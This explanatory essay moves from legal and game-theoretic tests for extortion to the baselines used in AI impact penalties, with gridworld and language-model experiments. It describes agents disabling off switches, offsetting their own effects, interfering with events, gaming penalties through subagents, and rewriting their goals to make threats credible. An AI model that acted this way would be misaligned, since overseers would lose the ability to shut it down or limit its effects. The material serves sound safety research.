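In *Wolf v Marlton* (1959), a couple had agreed to buy a house on a new development, then decided to divorce and wanted their deposit back. They told the developer that unless he cancelled the contract, they would complete the purchase and resell to somebody so undesirable that his other houses would lose value. Although they had the right to sell to anyone, the court held that such a threat was wrongful if they made it purely out of malice. Elhauge explains the ruling by arguing that the threat was contrived. If the couple couldn't have threatened the developer, they would have sold to the highest bidder, because looking only for undesirable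 buyers would probably have lowered their price.

In his next version of the case, the couple tell the developer that they are going to sell to a registered child molester, who has offered 10 percent more than the market price. They would make this sale even if they couldn't mention it to the developer, so they are giving him a warning. The developer is better off hearing it, because he can now pay them to cancel. If there were a second bidder with an equal chance, the couple could truthfully tell the developer that there was a 50 percent chance of the sale he feared, but telling him it was certain would be a contrived threat.

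Another case shows who gains and loses when courts refuse to enforce such deals. In *Alaska Packers' Association v Domenico* (1902), fishermen agreed to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus two cents a fish. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company couldn't find replacements in time, so it agreed. The court refused to enforce the raise. Elhauge compares this with an imaginary version in which another firm in Alaska has offered the fishermen $90.

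| | Fixed pay if they keep to the contract | Fixed pay if they walk out | Fixed pay with the raise | What happens if courts won't enforce the raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other job | $50 | $0, and they pay their own way home | $100 | They work for $50 |
| Rival offers $90 | $50 | $90 | $100 | They leave for the rival |

Let C be what the existing contract is worth to the threatener, M what it would be worth to him after the change he wants, and T what carrying out his threat would be worth to him. M is the highest, or he wouldn't ask for the change. The threat is contrived if M > C > T, as in the first row, and uncontrived if M > T > C, as in the second. Refusing to enforce the raise protects the company in the first row but hurts both sides in the second, because the fishermen lose $10 each and the company loses its fishermen.

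Elhauge argues that even the fishermen benefit in the long run if courts void contrived threats. A company that expected such threats would offer lower wages from the start, and might not build the $150,000 cannery that made the fishermen's work valuable. People also don't need contrived threats to bring about a change that creates more value than it destroys. If a new arrangement is worth $30 to one side and costs the other $20, the first can pay the second $25 to accept it.

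A contrived threat can be credible. A supplier who would lose money by refusing to deliver for good can still refuse one day at a time, because each day the customer has more reason to give in. Two other legal scholars, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, proposed that courts enforce any deal that a credible threat produces. Elhauge points out that this test can be circular. A supplier may carry out his threat only because he wants a reputation for doing so, and that reputation is worth having only if courts enforce the deals it gets him.

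The test removes the ability to threaten, so it also removes anything the threatener did to strengthen his threat. If a supplier borrows so that he can credibly say he is about to default, and would not otherwise have borrowed, his threat is contrived. The same is true of a seller who promises to supply a buyer at the market price, waits until she has no time to go elsewhere, and then demands more. Elhauge reaches the same verdict as Zimmerman on people who create the bad alternative, but by predicting what they would have done if they had been unable to threaten.

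The amount demanded matters too. Elhauge takes an example from the *Restatement of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law. A supplier has agreed to sell castings at 50 cents each, but the price of metal rises and he refuses to deliver for less than 75. His rivals charge 55 for the same castings but would take several months to deliver them. He might prefer breaking the contract to selling at 50, but he would probably have delivered at 55, so his threat not to deliver below 75 is contrived.

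### Benefits, blackmail and two hard cases

The test also applies to conditions that governments attach to benefits. In the Medicaid case, the prediction baseline seemed unclear because Congress might have abolished the old programme. Elhauge thinks the evidence is against this, because he found no sign that any significant group in Congress preferred no Medicaid to the old version, and Congress did not try to abolish the programme after the Supreme Court protected the states' existing funding. The threat to the old funding was therefore contrived. Congress offered the new money only to pay for the expansion, so the threat to withhold it was not contrived, and the Court let that condition stand.

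Blackmail needs a further explanation, because some blackmailers aren't making contrived threats. A reporter who has written up a scandal, for example, will publish it unless somebody pays her not to. Her subject would rather pay and she would rather have the money, so a deal benefits both. But the public loses a story it would otherwise have read. If the story is about a crime, Elhauge says, the public's interest in it outweighs the two parties' interests, so the deal should be void even though nobody coerced anyone.

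The test works less well when the threatener is habitually cruel. If Bill Gates is dying in an emergency room and a doctor demands $1 billion to treat him, Elhauge counts the threat as contrived because the doctor would otherwise have treated him for her usual fee. But under the same test, a doctor so callous that she would otherwise have let him die is only warning him, and the slave owner is only warning his slave, whom he would have beaten anyway.

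Elhauge replies that the harm will happen if the law forbids the deal, so the victim is better off if the law allows it. To prevent the harm, he argues, lawmakers should punish the harmful act more severely. This is sensible advice for a judge deciding whether to enforce a deal, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of whether the slave was coerced. The laws of slave societies also generally allowed the beating.

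Elhauge admits that his test doesn't help with one common kind of bargain. A shop might be worth $3,000 a month to its present tenant, who has built up trade there, and only $2,000 to anyone else. The landlord threatens not to renew for less than $2,700. This threat is contrived, because if he couldn't insist on a price he would take $2,000. The tenant's threat not to pay more than $2,300 is also contrived, because she would pay $3,000 if she had to. Both would be worse off if courts refused to enforce whatever rent they settle on, so Elhauge concludes that the test can't give either a right to escape the contract.

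### Alice's button

The same difficulty arises in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay about preventing threats between powerful agents, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

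| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demands nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice doesn't press it | $10,000 | $10,000 |

This seems to be plain extortion. Now suppose there is no button. A flood is about to destroy everything Bob owns, and Alice has the only pump. Storing the pump will cost her $500 if she doesn't lend it to him. If she lends it for nothing, they both keep their $10,000. If she charges him $1,000, she ends up with $11,000 and he ends up with $9,000. If they can't agree, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. The numbers are the same as before, yet many people would say Alice is selling Bob a service.

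To tell extortion from trade, we need a *default*, which is the name for the baseline in this literature.

| Default | If Bob pays | If he refuses and Alice does as she said | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob keeps his $10,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Extortion |
| Bob loses everything | Alice +$1,500, Bob +$9,000 | No change for either | Trade |

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the default could be what each person would do if they were simply maximizing their own utility. Pressing the button costs Alice $500, so she wouldn't press it by default, and her demand is extortion. But storing the pump also costs her $500, so she wouldn't keep it either, and charging Bob for it is extortion too. Elhauge's test gives the same result, because an Alice who couldn't bargain would lend Bob the pump for free. If storage were free and lending the pump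 cost her $200 in wear, she would keep it by default, and charging $1,000 would be trade by both tests.

The same essay treats *retaliation*, meaning harm done only in response to harm or uncooperative behaviour, as a separate category. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000, so the damage she can do for every dollar she loses falls from $20 to $4.40. Bob is also threatening to make someone worse off, but people usually find his threat more acceptable than Alice's. According to the essay, this is because most people are better off when victims can retaliate and worse off when extortion is possible.

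### A default that never happens

Researchers who study the decisions of AI agents have proposed more detailed conditions for extortion:

- the extorter does best if the victim gives in;
- the victim is worse off giving in than at the default;
- carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than dropping it, and worse off than at the default;
- carrying it out leaves the victim worse off than at the default.

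Alice's button meets all four conditions if Bob's default is to keep his money. If his default is to lose everything, it meets only the first. The third condition also excludes a vandal who loves blowing up cars and will spare yours for $10,000, because he would enjoy carrying out his threat.

The last three conditions all mention the default, and the two sides often disagree about what it is. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought it obvious that there should be no Soviet missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought it obvious that a country could put missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. When managers want to cut pay, a union may take the present wage as the default, while the managers take it to be whatever keeps the company profitable. If some weeks of talks produce a draft agreement, each side then treats any retreat from it as a loss,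 much as, in Baldwin's account, the recipients of yearly aid came to count on it.

A deeper objection is that the default can no longer happen. Once Alice has made her demand, Bob can only pay or refuse, and the payoffs of those choices are the same as they are with the pump. Why should he care about a comparison with something impossible? One suggestion is that some part of people's minds first works out that they shouldn't cooperate, and they experience the result as a feeling that they are being extorted, rather than recognising extortion first and then deciding not to give in. If that is right, "never give in to extortion" is nearly useless advice, because the difficult part is deciding which proposals count as extortion.

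The best reply is that the victim should consider his policy, meaning how others expect him to respond to proposals like this one. If Alice knows that Bob never pays, she has no reason to threaten him, since pressing the button would only cost her $500, and he keeps his $10,000. If she knows that he pays, he ends up with $9,000. Being known never to pay therefore protects people from extortion, but it hurts them in trade. If lending the pump costs Alice $200 and she knows Bob never pays for anything, she will keep it and he will lose everything. If she knows he will pay $1,000, he ends up with $9,000.

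This explains why an impossible outcome can matter. Bob can't undo the threat he is facing, but his policy affects whether people threaten him in the first place. This also means he doesn't have to agree with Alice about what is normal or fair, as long as he can predict how she would treat someone who never pays.

The policy test also helps with a photographer who sells an adulterous couple compromising pictures of themselves. If he caught them by accident while photographing something else and would have published the picture anyway, they do better if he knows they are willing to pay him not to. But if he waits outside hotels for such couples, he is there only because they pay, and they would do better if everyone knew that such couples never pay.

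In a third, harder version, suppose some photographers like to work near hotels and have no thought of blackmail. Their ordinary pictures bring in $100 a day and their costs are $150, so they stay in business only because couples pay them $80 a day to keep pictures private. Photographers who work elsewhere earn no such fees and soon give up the trade. If one couple refuses to pay, the photographer will still be there tomorrow. If all couples refused, he would lose $50 a day and eventually leave. A general policy of refusing would therefore protect couples even though nobody set out to extort them, just as it would if he had planned it. As with the hundred employers, the verdict depends on whether we change one person's conduct or everyone's.

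The policy test can tell Bob whether to deal with Alice at all, but not how to divide the gains from a trade. If Alice would lend the pump for anything over $200, Bob does best if she believes he will never pay more than $201. By that standard her price of $1,000 is extortion, but she could say the same about his $201, since she would do better if he believed that she never accepts less than $9,999. The landlord and the tenant have the same problem.

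It also assumes that Alice adjusts to Bob's policy. She might instead commit first to pressing the button whenever someone refuses. If Bob can predict this, he does better to pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when two agents can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. The agent who is worse at predicting may have an advantage, because it can make a commitment that the better predictor will see and have to adjust to.

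This matters for AI because designers want an agent that refuses extortion but still trades, and it can't distinguish the two by payoffs alone. The problem is worse if an agent can change its own goals. It could make itself enjoy blowing up cars, so that a demand for money to spare yours would look like an offer. Elhauge describes people who similarly work themselves into a rage to make their threats believable. He treats the anger as contrived if they wouldn't have got angry without the prospect of a deal, and the same reasoning would apply to an agent that rewrote its goals in order to bargain. But a victim who meets the agent only after the change may be unable to tell what it used to want.

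## What does an AI impact penalty compare the world with?

We needed a default for only two bank balances to tell extortion from trade in the Alice and Bob example, but a designer who wants an AI agent to do one job and leave everything else alone needs a default for the agent's whole environment. As with the vase and the omelette, the usual method is to reduce the task reward at every step by β times the deviation from a baseline state. Besides the weight β, the designer has to choose the baseline state and a *deviation measure*, which is the formula for how far the actual state is from the baseline, and a good choice of either one doesn't make up for a bad choice of the other.

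### A world in which the AI never came on

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives an AI the goal U = u − μR, where u is success at the task, R is impact and μ is the weight on impact. The paper puts a ceiling on u but none on R, so that success at the task can't make up for an enormous impact. The baseline for R is the world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP that she thinks this paper introduced the comparison with inaction.

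Armstrong and Levinstein would make the baseline a real possibility by sending the start signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI predicts the future given that the signal got through, and given that it didn't. The predictions cover billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R can then be the largest difference the signal makes to the probability of any combination of values. If one combination has a probability of 0.30 with the AI on and 0.27 with it off, and no other differs by more, R is 0.03. This difference is the absolute value of Dahl's p₁ − p₂, except that the action is switching on a machine instead of a president giving a speech.

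Using probabilities means that the AI isn't penalized for flukes. Suppose it makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, changes his mind, and decides the result. Nobody could have predicted how the apricots would affect his vote, so each candidate's chance of winning was almost the same with the AI on or off, and R stays low.

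This baseline has the same problem we saw in the example of the gang with a second collector. If the gas blocks the signal, the designers will probably notice and try again, so the world "without" the AI would have the AI in it an hour later. Anything the AI does would then count only as happening an hour early. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize this, and suggest that the AI might have to leave later attempts out of its prediction, much as we had to assume that Carlo stayed at home.

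They would also seal the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is running. The comparison then includes what the AI decides to do but not how people react to its existence. For Ada, this would mean counting her speech but not her presence at the table.

### Three baselines

Most later experiments use small simulated worlds in which the agent can choose to do nothing for one step, an action called the noop. Researchers have used these worlds to compare the three baselines that Krakovna and colleagues distinguish: the world at deployment (the *starting-state baseline*), the world if the agent had done nothing since then (the *initial inaction baseline*), and the world if it had done nothing instead of its last action (the *stepwise inaction baseline*).

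Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They point out that each baseline makes a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world is already arranged well. One who uses initial inaction assumes that it will become so if the agent does nothing. One who uses stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging it in response to the agent.

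Suppose a kitchen robot starts work at nine with 10 dirty plates in the sink. By noon, people have added 3 plates and the robot has washed 6, the last one just now, so 7 are left. The starting-state baseline is 10 plates, so the deviation is 3, which combines the robot's washing with the plates people added. The initial inaction baseline is 13, the number there would be if the robot had done nothing all morning, so the deviation is 6. The stepwise baseline is 8, the number there would be if the robot had not washed the last plate, so the deviation is 1.

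Washing a plate counts as a deviation from the baseline even though everyone wants clean plates. Marklund and colleagues note that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance. The task reward therefore has to outweigh the penalty for washing.

### How far is the world from the baseline?

Comparing two whole worlds is much harder than counting plates. Measuring how much matter has moved doesn't work. *Low impact agency* describes an AI that discovers its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. By that measure, killing every human would have a tiny impact compared with shifting the planets.

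A more promising approach is to measure what the agent could still do from the new state. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the policies it could follow. The discount γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and a change counts only if the agent can't reverse it.

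The simplest deviation measure is *unreachability*, 1 − R(actual state; baseline state). Its weakness is that any irreversible change makes it 1, so a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

Here s′ is the baseline state, sₜ is the actual state, and the sum runs over every state s in the set S.

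Suppose a robot can stand at either end of a hall that contains two vases, each either whole or broken. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. In the baseline, both vases are whole and the robot could reach all 8 states. Let γ be 1.

| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

Relative reachability does better than unreachability, but by less than it may seem. In a hall with more vases, each one the robot breaks adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so the eleventh adds only about 0.0005. This happens because the formula gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give more weight to the states people value.

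*Attainable utility*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer picks n auxiliary goals, each with its own reward, and lets V be the most reward the agent could collect if it pursued that goal from now on. The deviation is the average change in V:

d = (1/n) × Σ |V(s′) − V(sₜ)|.

Nobody has to want the agent to pursue these goals. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reasoned that breaking expensive equipment hinders many goals, probably including the one the designers would have specified if they had thought of everything. In one of their test worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

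Attainable utility counts gains as well as losses, while relative reachability as defined here counts only losses. Suppose the auxiliary goals are polishing vases and stacking crates, and the agent could earn 10 on either in the baseline. If it breaks a vase, it could earn only 4 by polishing, so the deviation is (6 + 0)/2 = 3. If it instead takes the keys to a forklift, it could earn 18 by stacking crates, so the deviation is (0 + 8)/2 = 4. A designer can change either formula to include or exclude gains, so whether to count them is a separate choice.

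Krakovna thinks an impact measure that ignores human preferences probably can't be useful. She told AXRP about an example of Stuart Armstrong's, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but people may mind a good deal if it was special in some way.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

In 2018 and 2019, Krakovna and colleagues tested every baseline with several deviation measures in *gridworlds*, which are small grids where the agent moves one square at a time. They designed each gridworld to bring out one kind of bad behaviour, so the results show that a penalty can cause that behaviour, but not how often it would do so elsewhere. To work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, they used a perfect simulator, which nobody has for a real kitchen.

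Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 seeds (training runs with different random numbers). They tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one for each penalty in each world. They scored agents from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, and the agents never received this score.

With relative reachability and a γ of 0.99, the agents behaved as follows:

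| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world | Box world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Saves the vase | Keeps the box movable |
| Initial inaction | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Keeps the box movable |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase | Keeps the box movable |

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry human, who eats it. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Once the human has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. A penalty that compares the world with its starting state counts this as a loss, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Blocking a change that the agent didn't cause, in order to avoid a penalty for it, is called *interference*. Under either inaction baseline, the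 human eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the agent gains nothing by stopping him.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 here, because it usually left the sushi alone. With the starting-state baseline, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0, so the penalty made them perform worse. Unreachability did no harm with this baseline only because the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices. Krakovna described this on AXRP as an artifact of the gridworld.

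The vase world has a similar belt, carrying a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Suppose it does so with 18 steps left in the episode, and loses 2 for each step on which the world differs from the baseline. It can leave the vase safely off the belt, or put it back after three steps and let it break. We can treat a vase that is back on the belt as matching a baseline in which it never left.

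| Baseline | Leaves the vase in safety | Puts it back after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | 50 − 18 × 2 = 14 | 50 − 3 × 2 = 44 |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 2 − 2 = 46 |

Under initial inaction, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the real vase stays whole. It does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. This is *offsetting*, which means undoing one's own earlier effects to return to the baseline. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, because the vase would have stayed there if the agent had done nothing. After that, the vase is safe in the baseline too, so putting it back would be a new change and would add another penalty of 2.

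Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty per step is p, the agent gets 50 − 18p for leaving the vase in safety and 50 − 3p for putting it back, so it does better putting it back whenever p is above zero. At a penalty of 3 per step, the agent would get −4 for leaving the vase in safety, which is less than it would get for never touching it, and 41 for putting it back.

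The experiments mostly support this. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With initial inaction and a γ of 0.99, unreachability and relative reachability both scored 0. Attainable utility also scored badly when it counted all changes. But when it counted only losses, the agent sometimes left the vase safe, probably because training hadn't converged. Every penalty worked with the stepwise baseline, and also with the starting-state baseline, which isn't surprising because the vase starts out whole.

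Initial inaction can also work if the penalty ignores whatever the agent could reverse. When γ is 1 and the penalty counts only losses, taking the vase off the belt adds no penalty, so the agent has none to offset. Relative reachability in this form did well in all three worlds. But a robot with such a penalty could rearrange all the furniture in a house without penalty, as long as it was able to move everything back. A designer who also wants to discourage such changes has to use the stepwise baseline.

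In the box world, the baseline made no difference. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. With unreachability, the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines. Whichever way it pushes the box, it ends up on the other side and can't restore the original position, so the penalty is the same and it takes the shorter route. With relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent avoided the corner, because a box stuck there rules out many more states and goals.

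Turner and colleagues found much the same in five gridworlds of their own, using attainable utility with 30 random goals and changing only the baseline. The agent stopped a pallet on its way to a human when the baseline was the starting state, and put a rescued vase back on the belt when the baseline was initial inaction. It did neither when the baseline was stepwise inaction.

### Should a robot close the door?

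The agent shouldn't put the vase back, but some offsetting is desirable. A robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries should close it afterwards. Suppose opening or closing the door changes the world by 2. Under initial inaction, the robot receives a penalty of 2 for every step the door stays open, so it closes the door promptly. Under stepwise inaction, it receives a penalty of 2 for opening the door and another 2 for closing it, so it does better by leaving the door open.

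*Low impact agency* discusses a compromise in which the agent plans several steps ahead and compares the plan's results with doing nothing from the start of that plan. A robot with a 20-step plan would then close the door. It would also put the vase back if the rescue fell inside the same 20 steps, so the agent still has an incentive to offset, but over a shorter period. This may still be an improvement, because undoing old changes is usually more dangerous than undoing recent ones. For example, people may have come to rely on a footbridge that a robot built last year.

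Neither baseline specifies that the agent should close the door and leave the vase alone. Closing the door and breaking the vase would both reverse something the agent did earlier, but people want the door shut and the vase whole. The stepwise baseline also needs predictions of later states for the penalty to cover delayed harm, and it can mislead when doing nothing is dangerous.

### Off switches and gains in power

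Suppose an agent can score 10 on each auxiliary goal if it keeps running and 0 if its operators shut it down. They will shut it down unless it disables its off switch. V is therefore 0 in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, and 10 if it disables the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch is 0 if only decreases in V count, and 10 if all changes count.

Krakovna and colleagues tested impact penalties in a gridworld where an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. With the initial inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, and left it alone when the same measures counted all changes. They didn't find this pattern in another gridworld, where an agent that is switched off gets stuck and the episode continues, so the result depends on how the simulation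 represents being switched off.

They had no results for the stepwise baseline in this world. Turner and colleagues tested it and found that their agent left the switch alone when it counted all changes and predicted several steps ahead.

Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with the starting-state baseline kept the agent from disabling the switch, but Turner and colleagues found that theirs did so only with a weight above 1. The results may differ because Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight weights, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default. In Turner's experiments, an agent with a weight above 1 also never finished the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent couldn't pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty for finishing was the whole weight λ. The task reward was 1, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which is negative when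 λ is above 1.

Counting all changes also discourages an agent from gaining power, if power means the ability to achieve many different goals. An agent that acquires money, computing capacity or the keys to a forklift can do better at many things, so V rises for many auxiliary goals, even if the designer chose them at random. *Low impact agency* describes this as a bonus of attainable utility, which it says also discourages self-improvement. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes later experiments with the same penalty.

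This protection has a drawback, because people often want an agent to gain abilities. A robot that learns its way around a warehouse becomes better at many tasks, and the penalty would apply to each improvement. Krakovna and colleagues similarly point out that penalizing all changes can hinder desirable ones more than penalizing only losses does.

An agent may also be able to evade the penalty by building a second agent to act for it. The penalty measures what the first agent could achieve, so if the first agent doesn't control the second, the first agent's V needn't change, however powerful the second becomes. *Low impact agency* reports that subagents can get round a rule against gaining abilities but not a rule against losing them. A designer who counts gains in order to limit power should therefore not rely on the penalty alone.

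### Larger worlds and language models

Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other state. A world with a billion states has a billion billion such pairs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test world, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper said both relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

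In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then got attainable utility to work in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent explore at random, trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the reward for the auxiliary goal. The penalty used the stepwise baseline, but they scored side effects against an initial inaction baseline, comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how those cells would have developed naturally.

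On four tasks, an agent with the penalty caused 28, 39, 63 and about 75 percent of the side effects that an otherwise similar agent caused without it. It also earned 11 percent more reward in the 39 percent case, where new cells kept appearing at random, but less in the 63 percent case.

The same experiment included a penalty for differing from the starting state. On the three static tasks, this penalty limited side effects about as well as the attainable utility penalty or better, but the agent earned somewhat less reward. On the task with new cells, the agent moved erratically and usually earned nothing. This failure is more informative than the sushi result because nobody had designed SafeLife to make the starting-state baseline fail. When the researchers raised the weight on the attainable utility penalty far enough, the agent with that penalty stopped moving.

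*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a follow-up to the work on relative reachability, proposes rewarding an agent for staying able to do tasks it might get later. It compares the agent with a *baseline policy*, which represents what happens by default and need not be safe or useful. The paper proves that, in a world without chance events, an agent with no task of its own can't do better than follow the baseline policy, so it has no reason to interfere. The proof doesn't address how to choose that policy.

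*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. Recent uses have been either small or quite different from the original idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopts the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. Its penalty counts only changes for the worse, and penalties of that kind failed to protect the off switch.

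*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses attainable utility in a theoretical design for an agent that accepts correction. The penalty is calculated from the agent's beliefs about the state, so the agent doesn't have to observe everything. The agent minimizes its impact first and considers the task only when choosing among the actions that remain. This strict ranking removes the need to choose β, but it brings back the omelette problem. If one of the auxiliary goals needs whole eggs, no reward for cooking is large enough to justify breaking them.

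Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a similar penalty to language models. They list three limits of attainable utility: someone has to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose the weight, and nothing guarantees how often the agent will do harm. In their method, several weaker models score each action the agent could take, and the penalty is

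Σ |score of the action − score of the baseline action|.

The weight changes as the agent works. In one setting, the target is an average of 0.10 violations per step. The weight rises by 0.09 after a violation and falls by 0.01 after a clean step, so it has no net change if one step in ten contains a violation.

They tested this on text adventure games in which players can lie, steal and kill. In one game, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 percent and earned a reward of 54. With a target of 10 percent, the rate was 10.9 percent and the reward was 49. In a second game, the same target reduced violations from 30 to 8.2 percent, but the reward fell from 435 to 332. They also tried the method on coding agents, where the baseline was the least thorough of several solutions, and again got close to their targets.

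A gridworld experiment compared the changing weight with a fixed one. The agent had to cross a grid without harming animals, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. With a fixed weight, an attainable utility agent was too cautious in winter and once stood still for 33 steps in a row. When the two methods did harm on about the same share of steps, the agent with the changing weight scored 70 and the other scored 62.

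The text games have no action for doing nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. The penalty therefore compares the agent's action with what a scrupulous player would do, which is much closer to a moralized baseline than to a prediction of what would happen without the agent. The baseline also depends on who counts the violations. In these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and counted the violations, so the low violation rates reflect its own standards. And because the penalty measures only the size of a difference, it penalizes an action that the weaker models rate as kinder than the baseline as much as one they rate as crueller by the same amount.

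## Why does the stepwise inaction baseline miss harms already under way?

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world after each of a robot's actions with the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing for that one step. Suppose a robot on a balcony lets go of a vase, which hits the ground three steps later. Right after the robot lets go, the vase is in the air instead of in the robot's grip, but it is still whole, so the two worlds barely differ. On later steps, the vase keeps falling even if the robot does nothing, so it also breaks in the baseline and the robot is not penalized for breaking it.

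Krakovna and colleagues catch such delayed effects by comparing two *inaction rollouts*, which are predictions of the states that follow a given state if the agent does nothing. One starts from the actual state, with the vase in the air, and the vase soon breaks. The other starts from the baseline state, with the vase in the robot's grip, and the vase stays whole. The robot therefore receives a penalty for the breakage as soon as it lets go.

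Their formula gives the state k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, so nearer states count for more and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a whole vase counts as 1, a broken one as 0, and γ is 0.9. The rollout from the baseline scores 1. The rollout from the actual state scores 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271, because the vase is whole only in the first three states, so the penalty is 0.729. If the vase took 20 steps to fall, the penalty would be only 0.12. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli instead compare the rollouts at a single future step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens later. Two steps ahead, for example, the vase would still be whole in both rollouts.

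### Braking at a red light

Rollouts penalize an agent for setting a harm in motion, but they don't give it a reason to stop the harm afterwards. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), showed this in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* with an agent that has to drive along a straight road from A to B. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving unless the agent does something. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing. If the agent does nothing, the car will run the light and hit the pedestrian, so the agent should brake, wait and accelerate again.

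Suppose the agent earns 100 for reaching B and loses 2 for waiting at the light, and hitting the pedestrian counts as a deviation of 30. We ignore the change in the car's own position to keep the sums short.

When the agent accelerates, the rollout from the moving car contains a collision and the rollout from the parked car doesn't, so the agent loses 30 at once, even if it is going to brake. When it reaches the light, doing nothing leads to the collision, so the collision is now part of the baseline and running the light adds no further penalty. If the agent brakes, it loses 2 and doesn't get the 30 back. If the deviation measure counts all changes instead of only losses, the agent loses another 30 for braking, because the pedestrian's survival is a change from the baseline.

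Under the initial inaction baseline, the car never leaves A and the pedestrian crosses safely. An agent that runs the light therefore loses 30 for every step on which the pedestrian is hurt, or 60 if two such steps pass before the car reaches B.

| Baseline | Runs the red light | Brakes and waits |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, counting only losses | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 30 − 2 = 68 |
| Stepwise inaction, counting all changes | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 30 − 30 − 2 = 38 |
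| Initial inaction | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 2 = 98 |

No penalty, however heavy, makes the stepwise agent drive to B and stop at the light on the way. If the collision counts as a loss of c and only losses are penalized, the agent gets 100 − c for running the light, 98 − c for braking and 0 for staying at A. Running the light always scores 2 more than braking, and once c is above 100, staying at A scores highest.

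The highwayman first announced that he would kill his victim and then asked for her money, so that his threat would count as part of the circumstances. The stepwise baseline also counts the agent's own act as part of the circumstances, though not by design, because it starts after the agent has accelerated. Setting the baseline before the first act gives the right answer in both cases.

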